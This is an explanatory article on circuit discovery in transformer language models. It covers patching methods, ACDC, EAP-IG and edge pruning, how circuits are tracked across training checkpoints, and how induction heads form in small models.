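# Using circuit discovery to study how transformers learn and to edit what they do

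## What is a circuit in a transformer, and how is it found?

A circuit is a small part of a transformer's internal computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or comparing two years. Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all present-day language models. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning in which researchers take apart a network's computation to work out which procedures it has learned. Researchers first looked for circuits to explain finished models. They now also follow circuits through training to see how an ability develops, and use them to choose which parts of a model to change to remove a behaviour or fix a fault. For editing, finding a circuit is only worth the effort if changing the parts it identifies works better than making a similar change elsewhere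 in the model.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the first token is e³ (about 20) times as probable.

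Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe what happens in between as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. Every layer then computes two further vectors and adds them on:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called the feed-forward block. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final token into logits.

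Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. When a token receives a large weight, researchers say the head attends to it. An MLP block works on each position separately, through a wide layer of units called neurons. Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other language model. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block.

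These parameters, or weights, are learned in training. The loss is a number that is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that came next. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining does this on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

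### From components to a graph

Every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later component receives the sum of everything earlier ones wrote. We can therefore draw the model as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge is the path from one node's output to another node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are far more edges than components because each attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and each of these inputs receives from the embeddings and from every head and MLP block in all earlier layers. Of the 32,491 edges, 31,320 lead into attention heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

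A circuit is a sparse subgraph that runs from the input to the logits and reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Each edge adds a term to a later component's input. Deleting that term would give later components an input unlike any in training, so researchers usually leave out an edge by replacing its term with the value from a different prompt, which requires a concrete task.

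### The running example: who receives the drink?

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small does it. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56 and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a sparse-feature study of the same model and task, recorded an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it required the model to predict the right token, not just rank it above the other name.

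Every method below compares this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has the same form but lacks the information the task depends on. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". No name then occurs twice, so nothing marks John as the wrong answer, and the two original names become about equally likely. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names. The contrast between the prompts determines which computation the method finds. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name with a randomly chosen one changes the task to preferring the right name over a random name.

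Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which fall into seven classes. The circuit identifies the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads also detect the repeat, but less directly. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. For example, after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once in a text, such a head helps the model complete the name the next time. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position what the preceding token was. In the "John" sentence, a previous-token head marks the word "and" as coming after "John", and the induction head at the second "John" matches that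 mark. Later heads in this circuit use the result only as a sign that "John" is repeated.

S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and carry the information about the repetition to the last token, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to John. The name-mover heads attend to Mary instead and copy her name into the output. These heads copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each of the three name-mover heads put that name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

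The heads mostly pass on information about position. Swapping in activations from sentences where the first mention of the subject was in a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Swapping in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

Two other classes of heads complicate this account. Negative name movers reduce the model's confidence in the correct name, which Wang and colleagues tentatively explain as a hedge against high loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers do little in normal operation, but when the researchers disabled all the regular name movers, the backups took over and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. This compensation is called self-repair.

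### Patching one activation at a time

Activation patching is the basic experiment behind nearly all of this work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The researcher first runs the clean prompt and then the corrupted prompt, storing every activation from both. In the third run, the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the other prompt and lets everything after it run as usual. If the logit difference changes a great deal, the component matters to the task.

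The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour needs that component. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

Older experiments often ablated a component by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used the component's mean output over sentences with the same template and different names, which removes information about which name appears but keeps the information that there is a name. Activations from a real corrupted prompt have the further advantage of being values the model actually produces.

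Ordinary patching doesn't show whether a head's large effect is direct or runs through other heads, because changing an early head alters everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the IOI study, restricts the change to chosen routes from a sender to a receiver and blocks those that pass through other heads. They worked backwards from the output. With the logits as receiver, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that helped the right answer, which they called name movers, and two others that worked against it. With the name movers' queries as receiver, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads. Two more rounds led back to the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

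Each round requires new runs for every possible sender, and someone has to decide which effects are large enough to follow up. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic version with fixed thresholds, and shortens the search by pruning heads first. It runs two pruning methods, a standard one and a variant that favours heads whose activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts, and discards only the heads that both would remove. This removed 56% of the search space on average and cut the running time by 60% to 93%. Pruning alone did not replace path patching, because it left larger circuits at equal performance.

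### Removing edges greedily

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the activation on the edge with its corrupted value. It then measures how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence increases by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

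On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. But its results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts. The order of the tests can also matter, because each test is run on a model that has already lost some edges, and Conmy and colleagues saw this in one case. Time is a larger obstacle, since the number of tests grows with the number of edges, and a model with 13 billion parameters has almost 3.9 million edges.

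### Estimating every edge at once: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, uses slopes to estimate the effect of patching each edge, so the edges don't have to be tested separately. The model runs once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, which gives every node's output in both cases. A backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, then gives the slope of the model's performance with respect to each node's input. Multiplying the change in the sending node's output by the slope at the receiving node estimates the patch's effect. For a pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover all 32,491 edges.

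The weakness lies in where EAP measures the slope, which is only at the clean prompt. If the model's response has levelled off there, the slope is close to zero and the edge looks irrelevant, even though replacing its activation would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues corrected for this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, takes the gradient at each blend, and averages. With five steps the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The score of an edge is then

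score = |(e_corr − e_clean) · average gradient|

where e_clean and e_corr are the sender's output on the two prompts and the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose an edge's activation has only two entries, with e_clean = (1, 0) and e_corr = (0, 1), and the average gradient of the logit difference is (0.3, −0.5). The change in activation is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and its dot product with the gradient is (−1)(0.3) + (1)(−0.5) = −0.8. Corrupting this edge should therefore lower the logit difference by about 0.8. The edge's score is the absolute value, 0.8. Taking the absolute value keeps edges that push against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers. Hanna and colleagues use the gradient of a loss, which is the performance measure with its sign reversed, but this gives the same score. If the gradient at the clean prompt were (0, 0), plain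 EAP would score this edge at zero.

Once the edges are scored, a circuit still has to be selected from them. Hanna and colleagues chose edges with a greedy search, which produced more faithful circuits than simply taking the highest-scoring edges, and then pruned any node left without an input or an output. On subject–verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, plain EAP's circuits at 100 and 200 edges had so many of these disconnected nodes that pruning removed everything. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, however, both fast methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits from actual patching scores soon passed 80%. EAP-IG takes roughly EAP's compute multiplied by the number of steps, which is still far less than running tens of thousands of separate patches.

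Both methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge with a strong positive effect at one position and a strong negative effect at another can score near zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. On IOI, guarding against this cancellation replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to another sample of the data replaced 3.9%. They therefore score each position separately. When prompts differ in length, they first divide the text into spans with a common role, such as "subject".

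### Learning a mask

Mask learning treats the search as an optimisation problem. Every edge receives a switch z between 0 and 1, and the receiving node gets the mixture

z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

Gradient descent adjusts the switches while the model's weights stay frozen. The objective penalizes differences between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, and also penalizes switches that stay on. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 sets each switch to on or off. An earlier technique, subnetwork probing, did this for whole components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the edges between them.

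The advantage is that the switches change together. EAP scores an edge with all the others intact, and ACDC scores it given whatever it has already removed, so neither weighs combinations of edges against each other. The price is memory, because edge pruning has to keep the output of every earlier component separate instead of adding it to a single stream. Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, on one Nvidia H100 processor and with about 96.6% of the edges removed each time:

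| Method | Computation | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence from full model, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one forward pass per edge tested | 18,783 s | No result | 0.92 |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | 21 s | 12,260 s | 3.47 |
| Edge pruning | One optimisation run over all switches | 2,756 s | 3,042 s | 0.25 |

Edge pruning took almost the same time for 100,000 prompts as for 200 because the number of optimisation steps was fixed. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were both worse than chance at this size. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced edge pruning, and it does not include EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues had published shortly before.

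Bhaskar and colleagues also applied their method to CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3,872,820 edges, as it evaluated true-or-false expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". A circuit of 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the total, answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the whole model. Finding it took 32 H100 processors. The circuit was still far too large to read through comfortably, and the researchers could interpret only a small region of it.

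### Faithfulness, sufficiency and necessity

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. The experimenter runs the clean prompt, gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and measures performance. To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues rescale the result as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's on clean prompts and b′ the full model's on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 that it does no better than the model with the relevant information taken away. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.56, the corrupted prompts give 0 and the circuit reaches 3.10, its faithfulness is 0.87. The IOI circuit did about this well by Wang and colleagues' own measure, which does not subtract a baseline: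 it fell short of the model by 0.46, or 13%.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. For example, a circuit that omits the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the model does. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures, both calculated over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The second is the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better and overshooting the model counts against a circuit as much as falling short.

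A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections stay intact during the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the behaviour when everything else is disrupted. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers disrupt it and leave the rest of the model alone. If the behaviour then fails, it needed the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. Each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so switching one off would have no effect. GPT-2 small is partly in this position because of its backup name movers.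 The team therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. Random choices of heads revealed little difference, but a deliberate search for damaging combinations found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This result matters more than the 87% faithfulness to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour, because such an edit relies on the circuit being necessary.

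### Choosing the unit

So far the nodes have been attention heads and MLP blocks. This choice takes the least compute, since GPT-2 small has 156 of them and a researcher can ablate each in turn within minutes. But it is coarse. A single MLP block takes part in many tasks, so knowing that it belongs to a circuit tells us little about what it contributes. Wang and colleagues excluded MLP blocks from their analysis, although disabling all the ones after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

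Using individual neurons as nodes gives a finer picture without extra training, but GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. There are too many edges to test one by one, so work at this level depends on gradient-based estimates. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

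Sparse autoencoder features are an attempt to avoid that problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few active units from a large set, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. These units often have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. However, each place examined in the model needs its own autoencoder, and a circuit made of features leaves unexplained whatever part of the activations the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. The benefit is also somewhat uncertain. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a single variable in a task, such as the position of the right answer, and found sparse autoencoder features no better than the plain dimensions of the activation vectors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons already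 yield compact circuits.

### Methods up to 2026

Until 2025, most new methods came with their own tests, so claims of progress were hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark standardized the tasks, corrupted prompts and measures. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Attribution methods and mask learning were best at locating circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, among these methods, the version of EAP-IG that blends the input embeddings had the best average score.

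Later work has mostly refined these two approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which entrants gained most by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. The work on neurons replaces the gradient in EAP and EAP-IG with another attribution rule, RelP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses either EAP-IG or RelP to extract a separate circuit for each prompt, taking the top 1% to 30% of nodes, and then chooses nodes for the task's circuit by how many of the prompts' circuits include them. Among mask-learning methods, *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the whole circuit at once while limiting the information that may pass through it. The method needs no hand-made corrupted prompts, and the paper reports smaller and more faithful circuits than recent alternatives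 on IOI and on the task with years.

Interactions between components are still hard to capture, because scoring edges one at a time misses pairs of heads that can stand in for each other. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) bases its search on these interactions and trains a dedicated algorithm, JuntaLearner, to find them. Researchers still don't agree on a best method, and the circuit found for a given task can vary with the method and the unit of analysis.

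## How is a circuit compared between one training checkpoint and the next?

To follow a circuit through training, researchers repeat the circuit search at every checkpoint and compare the results. They keep the task, the clean and corrupted prompts, the performance measure and the search method the same, so that only the model's weights differ.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits across checkpoints for four tasks in Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each. Eleven checkpoints cover the first 512 training steps, and the rest follow every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they scored edges with EAP-IG, then used binary search over circuit sizes from one edge to 5% of all edges. They searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's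 performance.

Each attention head and MLP block keeps the same position in the network throughout training, which makes the components of two circuits easy to match between checkpoints, but a component's position doesn't tell us what it does. Suppose one head copies names into the output at one checkpoint, and by the next it has stopped and another head does the copying. The circuit's list of components and the functions of the two heads have changed, but the algorithm is the same. The list can also stay the same while a head on it changes function. Components, functions and algorithms therefore each need their own measure.

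### Which components take part

The usual measure for components is Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes or edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, there are 140 different edges, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two random sets of 100 edges from a graph of 10,000 would share about one edge (100 × 100 / 10,000), for a similarity of about 0.005. A score of 0.43 can therefore be far above chance even though 40% of the edges have been replaced.

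The result also depends on which checkpoint is the reference. If a circuit of 100 edges loses five and gains five at every checkpoint, its overlap with the previous circuit (intersection over union) is always 95/105, or 0.90, which looks stable. But after 20 checkpoints, all of the original edges may be gone. Comparing every circuit with the final one reveals this drift.

Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's circuit with the final circuit and, in smoothed form, with earlier ones. They describe the smoothing as an average over all previous checkpoints with a decay factor of 0.5, so each comparison counts half as much as the next more recent one. However, the formula in the paper, 0.5·x(t−1) + 0.5·x(t), averages only two values. Smoothing makes long trends easier to see, but it also flattens sudden changes, which may be the events of interest.

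Plain Jaccard similarity counts a marginal edge as much as a vital one. A weighted version usually takes each edge's weights at the two checkpoints, adds up the smaller ones, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If edge A has a weight of 0.8 at both checkpoints, while edge B falls from 0.2 to zero and drops out of the circuit, the plain similarity is 1/2 but the weighted similarity is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. Tigges and colleagues got a smoother curve from weighted edges than from plain node sets.

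Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, measured the speed of change instead. Their change rate is

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (changes from checkpoint t to t+1) / (size of the initial circuit) × 100%

where n is the number of transitions between checkpoints and the changes are counts of nodes or edges. If additions and removals both count, the two circuits with 60 shared edges differ by 80 changes, which gives a rate of 80%. The rate depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so it can't be compared between studies that save them at different intervals.

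Edge rates also tend to be higher than node rates, because a node can stay in the circuit while most of its edges are replaced, but it cannot enter or leave without at least one edge changing. Wang, Hu and colleagues found edge rates two to three times as high as node rates during fine-tuning, but we should expect part of that gap from any reshuffling of the graph.

### What each head does

To measure function, researchers give each head a standard test and repeat it at every checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues took most of their tests from earlier studies of the head types involved:

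| Head type | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Observe attention on a batch of text | Average attention to the token just before |
| Duplicate-token | Repeat a sequence of tokens | Average attention to the earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | Repeat a sequence of tokens | Average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy |
| Name mover | Simulate full attention to a name | Share of names that reach the head's top five output tokens |
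| Successor | Feed in numbers, weekdays and months | Share for which the head favours the next item over all others |
| Copy suppression | Remove everything the head does except suppress repeated tokens | Share of the head's effect that survives |

Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of a token that appeared earlier in the text when the model already predicts it strongly. Each head's score is 1 − D₁/D₂. D₁ is the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions when only copy suppression is left in the head, and D₂ is the divergence when the head's whole output is replaced by its average. If D₁ is 0.04 and D₂ is 0.10, copy suppression accounts for 60% of the head's effect on the predictions.

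For the whole circuit, Tigges and colleagues summed each score over all the circuit's heads and normalised the total across checkpoints. A falling total is hard to interpret because there may be fewer heads of that type, or each may show the behaviour less clearly, and the remaining heads may have more influence on the output than before. A high score shows only that a head can do something in the test, not that the model relies on it for the task.

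### Whether the algorithm is the same

Tigges and colleagues addressed that problem for IOI by requiring evidence from an intervention as well. They included a head only if it scored above 10% on its functional test and ablating it through path patching reduced the logit difference. They then checked three steps of the algorithm with a ratio for each:

ratio = effect of the heads expected to carry out the step / effect of all heads that could influence it

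At the output, the expected heads are the name movers and copy-suppression heads. One step earlier, the S-inhibition heads should account for most of the influence on the name movers. One step before that, the induction and duplicate-token heads should account for most of the influence on the S-inhibition heads. All effects are absolute values. If the name movers and copy-suppression heads have a combined direct effect of 3 on the logit difference and all heads together have an effect of 4, the ratio at the output is 75%.

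The researchers identify the heads again at each checkpoint, so this ratio can stay at 75% even if every name mover is replaced by a new one. The ratio would fall if heads of another kind took over their function. In Pythia, the ratios stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even as individual heads changed roles.

This is better evidence for a stable algorithm than any overlap of components, but incomplete. The test at the earliest step is loose, because a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify. The ratios also don't show what the unclassified heads do, and those heads' contribution could change without altering the total. Above all, the method requires that someone has already worked out the algorithm, which is why Tigges and colleagues applied it to IOI and not to their other three tasks.

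### Whether different prompts use the same components

A circuit averaged over many prompts can hide differences between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares its per-prompt circuits using a measure called reuse:

reuse = average over prompts of (nodes in both the prompt's circuit and the shared set) / (nodes in the prompt's circuit)

The shared set contains the nodes that appear in at least a chosen percentage of the prompts' circuits. If a prompt's circuit has 20 nodes and 15 are in the shared set, that prompt contributes 0.75 to the reuse score. If reuse falls during training, the model is using more varied components across prompts, even if the average circuit looks much the same.

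The paper reports reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. With a cut-off of 95% of prompts, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined. The model was near chance on addition and multiple-choice questions for most of the main training run, so high reuse does not show that a working mechanism has formed.

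### Telling change from noise

Low accuracy also makes the circuits themselves less reliable. Suppose the full model's logit difference on IOI is only 0.05 early in training. A circuit then needs a difference of only 0.04 to pass the 80% threshold, and a few irrelevant edges might produce that by accident. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful, and they began testing the algorithm only once all the expected head types were present.

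Wang, Hu and colleagues are more optimistic. On arithmetic tasks that a pretrained Pythia model mostly failed, they found circuits with faithfulness of about 78% or more. They then altered between 10% and 90% of the data, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or a plus to a minus, and searched for circuits again. The edges found in the pretrained model were much more stable under these changes than those found in a model with random weights, so the search had found something learned and not just the layout of a transformer. But when a model gives wrong answers, a faithful circuit explains how it produces them. The stable edges may only detect digits and the format of a sum.

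Circuit size can distort the comparison even when the model performs well. With a threshold of 80%, a slight change in the scores may increase the number of edges needed from 100 to 200. Even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.5. Dividing the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit would give 1, showing that no edges had been lost. Another solution is to fix the size, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did by always selecting 5% of the edges. Faithfulness can then vary between checkpoints, so it has to be reported alongside the similarity.

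The most direct way to estimate noise is to repeat the search at the same checkpoint with a new sample of prompts. In Haklay and colleagues' IOI experiment, a new sample changed 3.9% of the top edges, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.92. The same score between two checkpoints in that setting would therefore be no evidence of change. The noise may be larger for other tasks or smaller samples, so it should be measured for each task and sample size. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for IOI and reported that larger sets did not give significantly better results.

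Circuits for other tasks are a harder baseline than random sets of edges. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both, whereas two random selections of 10% of the nodes would score about 0.05. A similarity of 0.56 between checkpoints could therefore come from general-purpose components that the model uses for almost everything. To show that a task's own circuit has persisted, its similarity over time should exceed its similarity to the circuits of other tasks. The search method also has to stay the same across checkpoints, because EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had a similarity of only 0.23.

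To test whether the model needs the circuit, which none of these comparisons shows, the same paper ablates the circuit and, separately, a random set of components outside it, matched in number and type. At the last OLMo checkpoints, the model correctly answered 93–98% of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Ablating a circuit based on the top 30% of nodes reduced this to 28–30%, while the random ablation reduced it to 38–63%. With the top 10%, the random ablation did as much damage as ablating the circuit, so the drop in accuracy at that size doesn't show that the search found the right components.

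### Following features instead of components

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the same information may lie along different directions at different checkpoints, and that a sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Before measuring whether an autoencoder feature has changed, researchers have to decide which later feature, if any, is the same one.

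One approach is to train a separate autoencoder at every checkpoint and match features that respond to the same text. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs features one to one to maximise their total similarity, and accepts pairs whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of these matches forms a feature's lineage. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) requires a correlation above 0.8. The number of surviving features therefore depends on the cut-off. A pair with a correlation of 0.6 would count as one surviving feature under the first rule, but as one feature disappearing and another emerging under the second. The counts also need a noise estimate, which researchers could get by training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint from different random starts and counting how many features fail to match.

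In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a method called SAE-Track, which starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one and briefly trains it on the new checkpoint's activations. Each feature keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so features don't have to be matched. The researchers justify this on the grounds that a single training step moves activations only slightly if gradients are bounded and the learning rate is low enough. However, saved checkpoints can be 1,000 steps apart, and small movements can add up. Some features did change meaning during training while keeping the same number.

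To measure how a feature forms, the researchers take the 25 or so tokens in context that activate it most at the final checkpoint and go back to see how similar the model's activations on them were earlier:

progress = average similarity among the feature's examples − average similarity among random examples

The subtraction matters because activations could become more alike throughout the model. In Pythia-410M, features for a single token, such as "century", scored highly from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, mostly formed gradually. Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions kept drifting after their meaning had settled. Because the examples come from the final checkpoint, this measure cannot detect features that formed midway through training and later vanished.

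A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints. It takes each checkpoint's activations on the same text and encodes them as a shared list of active features. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from those features, using a separate direction vector for each feature at each checkpoint. A feature can therefore change direction between checkpoints and still count as the same feature. If its vector is close to zero at one checkpoint, the feature is effectively absent there.

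*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. Between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of Pythia's training, features for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, replaced features for particular words. The shift continued after accuracy on the task had levelled off, so measuring performance alone would have missed this later change.

Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more of the crosscoder's units never became active. Comparisons over long stretches of training are therefore the least reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that drift can make a feature look new when only its direction has changed.

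## How does a circuit form in a small model?

Comparing checkpoints can show when a circuit appears, but not what caused it to appear. To find the cause, researchers mostly study transformers with one or two layers, which they can train many times and alter during training. Most of this work is on the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a circuit that adds numbers by treating them as angles.

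### Two heads in successive layers

As in the IOI circuit, an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the previous-token head's output. When "Mr" appears again after an earlier "Mr Dursley", its query matches the key at "Dursley" because that key records the "Mr" before it. The induction head then copies "Dursley" into the output.

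Researchers call this K-composition, because the keys of one head depend on the output of an earlier one. A standard one-layer model can't do this, since its keys contain no information about neighbouring tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a second way that GPT-2 also seems to get the same result. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

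### The jump in in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. They followed 34 transformers, each through a single training run.

In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the right token gets about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 as at position 50, in the geometric mean.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models developed no induction heads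 and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

All of this evidence is correlational, so some other change could have caused both the heads and the jump. The most plausible candidate, which Olsson and colleagues raise, is that the models learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction was only one of the results. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two separate events could easily fall between the same two checkpoints.

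They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head's key at position j was a mixture:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

Each head learned its own mixing weight s, between 0 and 1. A low s gives the head information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the timing alone, because changing when induction heads could form also changed when in-context learning developed. The evidence is still not specific to induction, since the mixed keys also make every other use of the preceding token easier.

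The most direct test of whether induction heads account for most in-context learning was ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from finished small models and from their checkpoints, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without MLP blocks, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, so the claim is well supported there. In small models with MLP blocks, they regard the result as only suggestive, because attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning together. They had no ablations for their large models, so the evidence there is correlational.

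### What holds an induction circuit back

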